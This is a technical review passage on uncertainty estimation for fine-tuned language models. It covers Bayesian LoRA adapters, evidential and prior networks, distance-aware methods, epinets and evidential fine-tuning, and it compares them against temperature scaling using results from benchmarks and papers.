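**Laplace-LoRA**, developed by Yang and colleagues, uses the curvature of the loss to fit a Gaussian around the weights of a trained adapter's $A$ and $B$ matrices. Even for 6 million weights, the full curvature matrix would have about 36 trillion entries, so the method represents the curvature of each adapter matrix with two smaller matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For an $A$ that turns 4,096 features into 8, these are 4,096 by 4,096 and 8 by 8. The larger one has as many entries as the frozen weight matrix, which would cancel LoRA's memory savings, so the method keeps only a compressed, low-rank version of it.

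Laplace-LoRA makes a prediction by drawing logits from the Gaussian given by the linearised model and averaging their softmax outputs. The adapter doesn't change, so a developer can add Laplace-LoRA to one that already works. The method also needs no validation set, because the training data determine the width of the prior.

**BLoB** fits the Gaussian during fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that a method applied afterwards is limited by the weights that ordinary training found. BLoB trains the means and standard deviations of $A$ together, using the same variational approach as Bayes by Backprop. It leaves $B$ without noise because LoRA sets $B$ to zero at the start, so that fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. Noise in $B$ would disturb the outputs from the first step, and averaging it away would take an impractical number of draws. For a 4,096 by 4,096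 weight matrix and rank 8, BLoB adds 32,768 standard deviations to the adapter's 65,536 weights, half as many as noise in both matrices would require.

**ScalaBL** needs far fewer extra numbers. A rank-8 update is the sum of eight simple components, each made from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) puts a random strength on each component:

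$$W_s = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_{\text{mean}} + s_{\text{sd}} \odot \epsilon_s)\,A.$$

Training fits eight means and eight standard deviations per weight matrix, along with ordinary $A$ and $B$. This narrows the ways in which draws can disagree. If $A$ turns an input into zeros, all draws give the same output at that layer, however unfamiliar the input is. BLoB doesn't have this limitation, because its noise changes $A$ itself.

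**Training-Free Bayesianization** (TFB) also starts from a finished adapter but does not compute curvature. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the posterior to one unknown number, a noise level $\sigma_q$ that all layers share. The method rewrites $B$ as a set of perpendicular directions, each with a strength, and divides $\sigma_q$ by each strength to set the noise in the matching row of $A$. With strengths of 2 and 0.5 and a $\sigma_q$ of 0.1, the rows get noise of 0.05 and 0.2. Multiplying by $B$ turns both into 0.1, so the weights vary equally in every direction the adapter uses.

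A binary search then finds the largest noise level that barely harms the model's predictions on a reference dataset. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares all four methods, used the fine-tuning data as the reference dataset and let the negative log-likelihood change by 0.3 percent. The search involves no gradient steps. But the researcher must choose the tolerance, and it is the same for 100 examples as for 10,000, whereas Bayes' rule would narrow the posterior as evidence accumulated.

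Several 2026 variants change what is random. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, give each component of the adapter an on/off switch and learn the probability that it is on. At rank 8, this allows 256 versions of each update with eight extra numbers. The method resembles Monte Carlo dropout, except that the dropout rates are partly learned from the data. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, generate both adapter matrices from much smaller random ones. They also pass the noise through a normalizing flow, a trainable transformation that can make the posterior non-Gaussian. Their method adds about 420,000 parameters in total and takes about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA.

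In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) use a small network to set the amount of noise in $A$ based on the input. The mean prediction of an adapted layer is the same as in ordinary LoRA, so a developer can merge the mean adapter into the base weights and run the model at full speed, drawing samples only to estimate uncertainty. In *BaRA*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also make the strength of each component depend on the input, so different questions use different numbers of components. Both designs depart from the original idea of a posterior, which depends on the training data and is the same for every question. A network that sets the noise based on the question is itself a predictor of uncertainty, and like any other predictor, it can be wrong about unfamiliar questions.

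| Method | What is random | When the spread is set | Extra numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | After fine-tuning, from curvature | Two 8 by 8 matrices and two compressed 4,096 by 4,096 ones |
| BLoB | $A$ | During fine-tuning | 32,768 |
| ScalaBL | Strength of each component | During fine-tuning | 16 |
| TFB | $A$ | After fine-tuning, by binary search | One for the whole model |
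| On/off switches | Which components act | During fine-tuning | 8 |

### Tests with little left to learn

Yang and colleagues tested their method by fine-tuning Llama 2 on six sets of common-sense questions with fixed options. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, or to "true" and "false", and measured accuracy, calibration error and negative log-likelihood. Nearly all later work copied this procedure.

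Samplawski and colleagues object that most of these datasets have too little headroom, meaning that fine-tuning hardly improves the model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.912 before fine-tuning and 0.918 after. Their detailed results list the second score as 0.912 too, which would mean no gain. When an adapter adds so little to the model, there is little uncertainty about its contribution to estimate. The earlier tests on such data therefore mostly measured how well each method adjusted confidence in answers the model could already produce before fine-tuning, which simpler tools can also do.

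The benchmark adds tasks on which the model has more to learn:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Log-likelihood loss before | Log-likelihood loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Winogrande, 640 examples | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| Circuit Logic | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| SLAKE, medical images | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
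| Symbolic regression | 0.673 | 0.966 | 1.918 | 0.092 |
| MathVerse | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |

In Winogrande, a model chooses which of two names fits a gap in a sentence. Fine-tuning on 640 examples raised accuracy by 25 points but made the loss much worse, because the model became very confident in its remaining mistakes. Bayesian adapters are meant to prevent this overconfidence. The result was worse on MathVerse, which pairs mathematics questions with diagrams. The model learned almost nothing from the training data and still became far more overconfident.

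The gain on Circuit Logic, where the model works out whether a drawn logic circuit outputs true or false, is probably smaller than it looks. In a related experiment, several adapters that had failed to learn the task scored 0.613, which suggests that one of the two answers is correct for 61.3 percent of the questions. A model that always gave the other answer would score 0.387, which is the same as the starting score.

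### Bayesian adapters against temperature scaling

Samplawski and colleagues tested nine methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and on versions with 2 to 8 billion parameters that also accept images. The adapters had rank 8. The sampling methods used ten samples per prediction, and each result averages four training runs with different random seeds. The table below shows results for the 8-billion-parameter text model, with calibration error (ECE) first and negative log-likelihood second in each cell.

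| Method | Winogrande, 640 examples | Winogrande, 10,234 examples | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.227 / 2.614 | 0.053 / 0.362 | 0.079 / 0.833 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.126 / 0.583 | 0.058 / 0.369 | 0.028 / 0.277 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.225 / 2.373 | 0.053 / 0.359 | 0.079 / 0.839 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.198 / 1.803 | 0.052 / 0.358 | 0.065 / 0.640 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.189 / 0.605 | 0.023 / 0.338 | 0.429 / 0.853 |
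| TFB | 0.199 / 1.867 | 0.041 / 0.361 | 0.065 / 0.578 |
| BLoB | 0.108 / 0.613 | 0.035 / 0.356 | 0.030 / 0.258 |
| ScalaBL | 0.125 / 0.648 | 0.023 / 0.390 | 0.036 / 0.264 |

Temperature scaling, which fits one number and needs one pass per prediction, was about as good as BLoB and ScalaBL on ARC-Challenge and the small Winogrande set. It was clearly better than TFB, dropout and the ensemble. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. Samplawski also led the work on ScalaBL, so this advice goes against the group's own method.

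The comparison favors temperature scaling on Winogrande, where the validation set had 30,164 labelled questions, 47 times as many as the small training set. In practice, someone with that many labels would fine-tune on more than 640 of them. ARC-Challenge had a more realistic split, with 299 validation questions and 1,119 training questions, and temperature scaling did just as well there. Temperature scaling fits a single number, which takes few examples, so the large Winogrande set may not have helped much, but the benchmark results don't establish whether it did.

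The benchmark also leaves out AUROC, so it doesn't directly measure how well each method ranks wrong answers below right ones. This matters because BLoB can improve that ranking, while temperature scaling can't when there are only two options, since it keeps the confidences in the same order. On the small Winogrande set, BLoB had a lower Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) than temperature scaling, at 0.341 against 0.366, although its negative log-likelihood was slightly higher. Its answers were also about one percentage point more accurate, so the lower Brier score doesn't prove that it ranked them better.

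More training data removed most of the differences between methods. On Winogrande, the negative log-likelihood of ordinary LoRA fell from 3.03 with 160 examples to 2.61 with 640, 1.42 with 2,558 and 0.36 with 10,234, while BLoB's fell from 0.72 to 0.61, 0.44 and 0.36. A posterior should behave this way because more data leaves less uncertainty, but this limits the use of Bayesian adapters to small datasets. ScalaBL's more cautious predictions still reduced its accuracy at the largest size, where it scored 0.825 and ordinary LoRA scored 0.859.

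On the smallest base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, BLoB trained on 640 Winogrande examples had a calibration error of only 0.016. But its accuracy was 0.501 and its negative log-likelihood 0.694, almost exactly what a coin toss between two options would give. Ordinary LoRA reached an accuracy of 0.574 on the same data, with a calibration error of 0.401. BLoB's penalty for moving away from the prior apparently outweighed the little that the model could learn from the examples, so it learned nothing and gave the two options about equal probability. Reporting only calibration error would make this result look like a success.

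### Memory and time

Laplace-LoRA used far more memory at prediction time than any other method, and its memory use grew steeply with the size of the base model. Its calibration was also erratic. On the easier ARC questions, the 14-billion-parameter model was right 97.2 percent of the time but had a calibration error of 0.408, which implies an average confidence of only about 0.6. But on the largest Winogrande set, Laplace-LoRA was among the best methods. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that small training sets give a poor estimate of the curvature, though they offered this explanation for weak results in a different experiment.

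The sampling methods needed almost no extra memory because the program computed the ten draws one after another, but they were all much slower than ordinary LoRA. Adapters sit in every attention layer, so changing the first one changes everything computed after it, and each draw needs its own pass through the whole network. None of the sampling methods was significantly faster than the rest. ScalaBL adds only 16 numbers per matrix, which saves storage and training memory but doesn't make its answers any faster. Training took roughly 5 to 20 minutes per run on a single graphics processor for every method.

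### Unfamiliar inputs and choosing what to label

Temperature scaling can provide good calibration on familiar questions. The stronger argument for a posterior is that its draws should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which Samplawski and colleagues tested in several ways.

In one test they fine-tuned a model on SLAKE, a set of yes/no questions about medical scans, and then added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Every method lost accuracy. Ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA gave much more uncertain predictions. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

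That last result makes the others harder to interpret. Temperature scaling lowers confidence on clean and noisy images alike, so lower confidence on mistakes doesn't show that a method detects noise. The comparison used the average prediction's entropy on misclassified images. This entropy combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so mutual information would have been a more direct test.

In another test, models were fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and then asked about five school and university subjects from MMLU. With the 8-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling had the lowest negative log-likelihood of all nine methods in computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics, while ScalaBL did best in biology. In physics, temperature scaling scored 0.965, against 1.039 for ScalaBL and 1.215 for BLoB. A posterior should have had an advantage in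 this test, because the temperature came from OpenBookQA and might not suit other subjects. The test has the same headroom problem as the older ones, since the answers depend mostly on pretraining, but it doesn't support the idea that Bayesian adapters handle a change of subject better.

Results were mixed when the form of the problem changed. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on written logical formulas, then tested on the same kind of problem drawn as a circuit. BLoB was more accurate than ordinary LoRA (0.740 against 0.645) but had a higher calibration error (0.145 against 0.108).

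The clearest benefit appeared in active learning, which uses a model's uncertainty to choose the examples to label next. The task was to pick which of four formulas had produced a plotted curve. Each method began with ten labelled plots. In every round it trained a new adapter from scratch, scored 1,000 random unlabelled plots and received labels for the ten with the highest scores. Ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling scored the plots by entropy. The Bayesian methods used mutual information, which is low when all the draws agree that the answer is uncertain. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty should help here, because an unreadable image would have high entropy but would teach the model nothing.

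All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower negative log-likelihood than the others in this test. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by ensembles and TFB, while BLoB was only about as good as dropout. Part of the gain may come from an advantage Bayesian adapters have on tiny training sets like these, rather than from better choices of what to label. They also had much lower losses on tiny training sets in the Winogrande experiment, where every method learned from the same examples. Training all the methods on one shared selection of plots would separate the two effects.

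These results changed little with the rank of the adapter, and they were similar for a model from Google's Gemma 3 family on Winogrande and SLAKE. They suggest that Bayesian adapters are useful to developers mainly when the base model doesn't already know the task, there are few labelled examples, and there is enough time for about ten passes per answer.

### What the adapter's posterior leaves out

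Every draw contains the same $W_0$, so the posterior includes no uncertainty about the pretrained weights. Suppose the pretraining text mentioned one village church 200 times and another only twice, and the fine-tuning data contain legal questions. The model had much less evidence about the second church, but the fine-tuning data contain no information about this difference, and the width of the adapter's posterior depends only on the legal questions.

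Noise in the adapter may still make the draws disagree more about the rarely mentioned church, if small changes to the weights easily change the model's answer. This would be useful, but it would measure how fragile the answer is, and a stable answer can still be false. If pretraining taught the model a common misconception, the draws will probably all repeat it. The omission matters most for general-purpose assistants, because most of the facts they state come from pretraining.

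There is also little evidence on how well Bayesian adapters work for free writing. Every task in Bayesian Adaptation Gym has fixed options or a yes/no answer, and Zhang and colleagues likewise treat their reasoning tasks as a choice among candidate labels. Coscia and colleagues let the model write a response to common-sense questions, but they searched it for a keyword such as "true" and scored only accuracy. They tested the uncertainty estimates on other tasks, such as predicting an electronic property of porous crystals, where the estimates tracked the model's errors better than those from an ensemble of LoRA models did.

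Lin and colleagues come closest to testing open-ended text. They tested their method on mathematical reasoning with models of 14 and 30 billion parameters, and on language modelling with WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They report reductions of up to 84 percent in calibration error and 76 percent in negative log-likelihood across their experiments. But language modelling scores the probability of each next token in an existing text, and a mathematics problem usually has one answer that a program can check. Neither test shows whether the draws would disagree about a false sentence in a biography or a medical summary.

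Extending the methods to free-form text raises a problem that multiple-choice questions don't. If the program averages the draws of the adapter weights at every token, it measures disagreement over wording as well as facts. If it uses one draw for each whole answer and compares the finished answers by meaning, random decoding also makes them differ. To separate the effect of the weights from that of decoding, it would have to generate several answers with each draw and check whether answers from different draws differ more than answers from the same draw. With ten draws and five answers each, that takes 50 answers per question.

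## Networks that output their own uncertainty in one pass

Single deterministic models estimate uncertainty without the repeated passes that Bayesian adapters need. Some output the parameters of a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predicted probabilities, and its width represents the uncertainty. Others measure how far an input lies from the training data. Researchers have adapted only a few of these models to language modeling.

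### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning changes the last step of a classifier. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, removed the softmax and used the network's outputs to set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. For an input with $K$ possible classes, the computation has four steps:

1. The network computes one raw output $o_k$ for each class, as usual.
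2. A function that never gives a negative result turns each raw output into evidence $e_k$. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many later versions use softplus, $\log(1 + e^{o_k})$.
3. Adding one gives the Dirichlet parameters, $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$.
4. The sum of the parameters is the Dirichlet concentration $S$. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, and the uncertainty is $u = K/S$, which researchers call vacuity.

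Step 3 matches the coin example, where each Beta parameter was a count plus one. Evidence therefore resembles a count of observations, but the network estimates it from the input rather than by counting. An ordinary network estimates a logit the same way.

Suppose a network with three classes outputs the parameters (2, 2, 2) for one image and (200, 200, 200) for another.

| | (2, 2, 2) | (200, 200, 200) |
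|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each class | 1 | 199 |
| Concentration | 6 | 600 |
| Mean probability of each class | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Standard deviation of each probability | 0.178 | 0.019 |
| Vacuity | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Mutual information | 0.21 bits | 0.002 bits |

As with the two coins, the probabilities alone are the same in both cases, and only the concentration tells them apart.

The network learns these numbers from ordinary class labels. For one training example, the loss is

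$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \Big(y_k - \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\Big)^2 + \frac{\alpha_k (S - \alpha_k)}{S^2 (S+1)} \right] + \lambda_t \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\big),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the mean prediction and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The KL term is a regulariser that penalises evidence for wrong classes. It uses $\tilde{\alpha}$, a copy of the parameters in which the right class is reset to 1, so evidence for the right class has no penalty. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, because a full penalty from the start could push the network into answering "I don't know" to everything.

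The regulariser is mainly what keeps the concentration low. If the first class is right, the error and variance terms add up to 0.76 for (2, 2, 2) and 0.67 for (200, 200, 200), so without the regulariser the more concentrated output would have the lower loss, even though it gives the right class no more probability. At full weight, the regulariser adds a penalty of 0.32 to the first output and 6.57 to the second. The totals are then 1.08 and 7.24, so the less concentrated output has the lower loss. For (200, 1, 1) the penalty is zero and the whole loss is about 0.0002, so nothing stops the network from adding more evidence for the right class.

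Sensoy and colleagues demonstrated the method by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. Between 60 and 100 degrees, an ordinary network classified the digit as a 2 with high confidence. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

The regulariser also has a side effect when labels are random. Suppose a network is trained to predict coin B's tosses, half of which are heads. The regulariser penalises evidence for whichever side did not come up, so it penalises evidence for both sides over the training data. At full weight, the average loss is lowest at about Beta(1.1, 1.1), however many tosses the data contain. This is close to the uniform prior for an untossed coin, whereas Bayes' rule gave Beta(101, 101). In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) suspect this regulariser of coupling aleatoric and epistemic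 uncertainty, and their experiments connect the concentration to misclassification. A low concentration may therefore mean only that the network often misclassifies similar inputs. Theorists have since proved more general limits on what the concentration can measure.

Evidential networks can also be hard to train. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) proved in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that an example with zero evidence for every class produces no gradient, so the network learns nothing from it. Suppose the logits are −2, −3 and −4 and the third class is right. A softmax gives that class a probability of 0.09, and the gradient on its logit is −0.91, so training raises the logit strongly. ReLU turns all three logits into zero and has a slope of zero there, so no gradient reaches them. Softplus keeps some gradient, but its slope at −4 is only 0.018.

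On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, an evidential network with ReLU reached about 36 percent accuracy, nearly 40 points below an ordinary softmax network. To address this, Pandey and colleagues added a loss term that encourages evidence for the right class.

In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, evidential deep learning was consistently worse than a single ordinary network at withholding doubtful predictions. It was also among the worst methods at recognising images from unrelated datasets. Both results also held for PostNet, a variant that bases its evidence on how densely training examples surround an input.

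### Prior networks

Evidential training uses only familiar examples, so nothing in its loss tells the network what to do with unfamiliar ones. Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), also output Dirichlet parameters, but they learn from both kinds. The loss has one term for each:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha^{y}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x)))\big].$$

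With three classes, the target $\alpha^y$ for a labelled example of the first class might be (100, 1, 1), where the developer chooses the value 100. For an out-of-distribution example, the target is (1, 1, 1). Davies and colleagues conclude that evidential and prior networks behave differently because one kind is trained on out-of-distribution examples and the other is not.

The examples have to represent every kind of unfamiliar input the network might receive later. The developer of a traffic-sign classifier can cover many of these with photographs that contain no signs. For a language model trained on most public text, it is unclear what to use. Random characters are unlike the training data, but users rarely type them. A question about an obscure village church better represents what the model can't answer, but it has the same form as a question about a famous cathedral. To collect such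 questions, the developer would already have to know which facts the model lacks.

Events after the end of the training data are clearly unfamiliar to the network, but the developer has no text about them at training time. The developer could hold out the last few months of text as a substitute. The network might then learn to lower its concentration whenever the text contains a recent date, which wouldn't help with an obscure fact from 1850.

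Narrower tests have similar difficulties. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, points out that the letters A to D have no fixed meaning in a multiple-choice exam, because they label different answers in each question. A set of questions can differ from the training set in source, subject or format, and McNamara argues that researchers need to separate these differences before calling a set out-of-distribution.

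### Distance-aware networks

Another approach avoids the need to train on unfamiliar examples by measuring how far an input lies from the familiar ones. But ordinary training doesn't preserve the distances between inputs. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs can discard everything else about a photograph, so a truck may end up with nearly the same internal features as a cat, which researchers call feature collapse. An output layer that receives only those features can't detect that the truck is unfamiliar.

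A distance-aware network therefore needs features that stay apart when the inputs are far apart and close when the inputs are close:

$$L_1 \, \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 \, \|x - x'\|.$$

Spectral normalisation helps enforce this. It scales a weight matrix down when its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, is too high. The bound then follows from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that a block computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most 0.5, two inputs that are 4 apart must be between 2 and 6 apart after the block. The lower bound weakens with depth, falling to about 0.004 after ten such blocks.

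Three designs from 2020 and 2021 use such features in different ways.

**DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification), by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, keeps a central point for each class. An input's score for a class is $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is its distance from that class's point. The score is 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. The scores don't have to add up to one, so an unfamiliar input can score low for every class. DUQ uses a penalty on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, instead of spectral normalisation.

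**SNGP** (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), by Liu, Lin and colleagues, combines spectral normalisation with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. This layer gives each logit a mean and a variance that grows as the features move away from the training data. To make a prediction, the model divides the logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance. In a two-class problem, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 when the variance is zero and 0.71 when it is 10. This resembles temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input.

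**DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty), by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, keeps the ordinary softmax and uses its entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. If all these Gaussians have low density at a new input's features, DDU assigns the input high epistemic uncertainty. Fitting the Gaussians takes little work, but the network must be trained with spectral normalisation.

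The distance guarantee depends on residual connections and on layers with a known limit on how much they can stretch their inputs. A layer that reduces the number of dimensions can merge inputs that were far apart. A trained network without these properties usually needs retraining. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have residual connections, but *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard dot-product attention has no fixed limit on how much it can stretch its inputs.

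Text also has no obvious measure of distance for a network to preserve. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two paraphrases may have no words in common. A useful language model has to place the two drug sentences far apart and the paraphrases close together. The SNGP paper tests the method on BERT, a small language model from 2018, but the task is sorting customers' requests into a fixed list of intents.

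*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) examined this group of methods on image tasks. The methods detected out-of-distribution inputs well and could handle realistic problems, including labelling every pixel of a street scene. However, their uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated when the researchers changed the images gradually. A method that can separate two clearly different datasets may still give uncertainty estimates that don't rise in step with errors. The study used networks that are now several years old and didn't cover language models.

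More recent results are mixed. In Hofman and colleagues' active-learning test on CIFAR-10, DUQ came close to ensembles while using one model. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, added DUQ and SNGP to an already trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On RACE, a set of four-option reading-comprehension questions, DUQ's accuracy was 21.5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. SNGP averaged 45.7 percent and varied widely between runs, while the model could reach 89.7 percent without such changes. SNGP still separated familiar from unfamiliar questions well, but that is little use when over half the answers are wrong. Both methods normally shape the features during training, so the test mainly shows that developers can't simply add them afterwards.

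### Epinets

Epinets are small networks that work alongside a base network. Osband, Wen and colleagues introduced them in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). An epinet takes the base network's features and a random vector $z$, called the index, and adds a correction to the logits:

$$f(x, z) = f_{\text{base}}(x) + f_{\text{epinet}}(\text{features}(x), z).$$

Part of the epinet keeps its random starting weights. The rest learns to cancel that part's effect on the training data, so the output for those inputs should hardly depend on $z$. On unfamiliar inputs the cancellation may fail, and the output then varies with $z$. Only the small epinet runs repeatedly, while the large base network runs once, so the method is much faster than an ensemble. Developers can train the two networks together or add an epinet to a frozen base network. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*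 (2022), Osband and colleagues used an epinet to choose training examples for BERT, and BERT reached the same performance with half as much data.

### Evidential fine-tuning of language models

*Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) adapted evidential learning to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The method, IB-EDL, fine-tunes a LoRA adapter and treats the logits of the option letters as raw evidence. It also adds an information bottleneck, which limits the information that reaches the output from the input. The bottleneck is meant to stop the growth in evidence for the right answer, which the original regulariser doesn't restrain.

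For each option, the model outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ instead of one raw value. The program draws about 20 sets of raw values from these Gaussians, converts each set into Dirichlet parameters and averages the loss. It then adds a penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_j \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\log \sigma_j \right).$$

The penalty grows with the square of the mean. Before multiplication by $\beta$, it is 2 for a mean of 2 and 50 for a mean of 10. To make a prediction, the program averages the sampled raw values and computes the Dirichlet parameters from the average. All the sampling happens after the last layer, so the transformer runs only once. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that predicts over its whole vocabulary, the method adds 1.95 percent to the parameter count and 1.98 percent to the computation.

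Limiting the evidence also limits confidence. With four options and evidence $e$ for only one of them, the top probability is $(e+1)/(e+4)$. Evidence of 10 gives a top probability of 0.79, and evidence of 96 gives 0.97. The penalty therefore softens overconfident predictions, much as temperature scaling does.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, IB-EDL had a lower calibration error (ECE) than ordinary fine-tuning, at 0.028 compared with 0.197 on ARC-Challenge and 0.023 compared with 0.105 on OpenBookQA. Accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. When Li and colleagues corrupted 30 percent of the training labels, IB-EDL scored 68.5 percent on ARC-Challenge and ordinary fine-tuning scored 57.7 percent. Another evidential variant did better than both, at 71.3 percent. They didn't compare IB-EDL with temperature scaling.

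Akturk, Sahin and colleagues made that comparison in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (November 2026), which tested several methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Two members of the team had also worked on IB-EDL. The table gives the calibration error on six sets of questions, averaged over five runs.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | RACE | SciQ |
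|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.131 | 0.047 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| IB-EDL | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| BLoB | 0.123 | 0.055 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.016 |

Temperature scaling had a lower calibration error than IB-EDL on five of the six sets, and a lower negative log-likelihood on five. It probably needs only a few hundred labelled validation questions. Akturk and colleagues found that the results of a related method with two fitted parameters hardly changed when they used only a fifth of the validation data, except on ARC-Challenge, where this left about 60 questions. They also applied temperature scaling to IB-EDL, which changed its log-likelihood by at most 0.014, so a single temperature could add little to what the bottleneck had already done.

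An evidential model might still be better at recognising unfamiliar questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on OpenBookQA, and its vacuity separated OpenBookQA questions from those in three other sets with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.95.

McNamara tried to reproduce these figures and found an error in the released code. The program scored OpenBookQA with four options but the unfamiliar questions with five. Two of the three unfamiliar sets came from ARC, where 99.5 percent of the questions have four options. Because vacuity is $K/S$, the number of options affects it directly. With a concentration of 20, the vacuity is 0.20 for four options and 0.25 for five, so the unfamiliar questions looked more uncertain whatever the model knew about them. McNamara reran the code with four options throughout:

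| Unfamiliar questions | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options | Original evidential method, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.601 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.546 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.650 |

CommonsenseQA has five options, so McNamara had to drop the questions whose answer was the fifth, which also changed the test set. An independent implementation of both methods gave similarly weak results. Vacuity still worked well on mathematics questions from MMLU, which differ more from OpenBookQA. The AUROC was 0.865 for IB-EDL and 0.918 for the original method, so the bottleneck didn't help there. The low scores on ARC are also weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because ARC and OpenBookQA both contain school science questions and a good model may have similar vacuity on both.

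The five-option setting first appeared in the code for Laplace-LoRA and spread to later projects. McNamara argues that it doesn't distort comparisons within each study, because all the methods used it. But the setting probably favoured evidential models over ordinary ones. A softmax can give a nonexistent fifth option almost no probability, but an evidential model always gives it a Dirichlet parameter of at least 1. This lowers the top probability on the unfamiliar questions even when there is no evidence for the fifth option.

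### The Evidential Transformation Network

Chun and colleagues published the Evidential Transformation Network (ETN) in April 2026. It leaves the base model frozen and converts its logits into Dirichlet parameters. A small network reads the model's last hidden state and outputs the two parameters of a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. The program draws a scale factor $a$ from that distribution and computes

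$$\alpha = \mathrm{softplus}(a z) + b,$$

where $z$ holds the logits and $b$ is a learned number that is the same for every option. It repeats this for 20 draws of $a$ and averages the resulting probabilities.

For four options with logits of 2, 0, −1 and −1, and with $b = 1$, setting $a = 1$ gives a concentration of 7.4 and a probability of 0.42 for the top option. Setting $a = 10$ gives 24.7 and 0.85. Multiplying by a positive number, applying softplus and adding the same $b$ all preserve the order of the options, and ETN therefore has the same accuracy as the frozen model. Chun and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each option and a full matrix, but these often reduced accuracy, and the single factor worked best overall.

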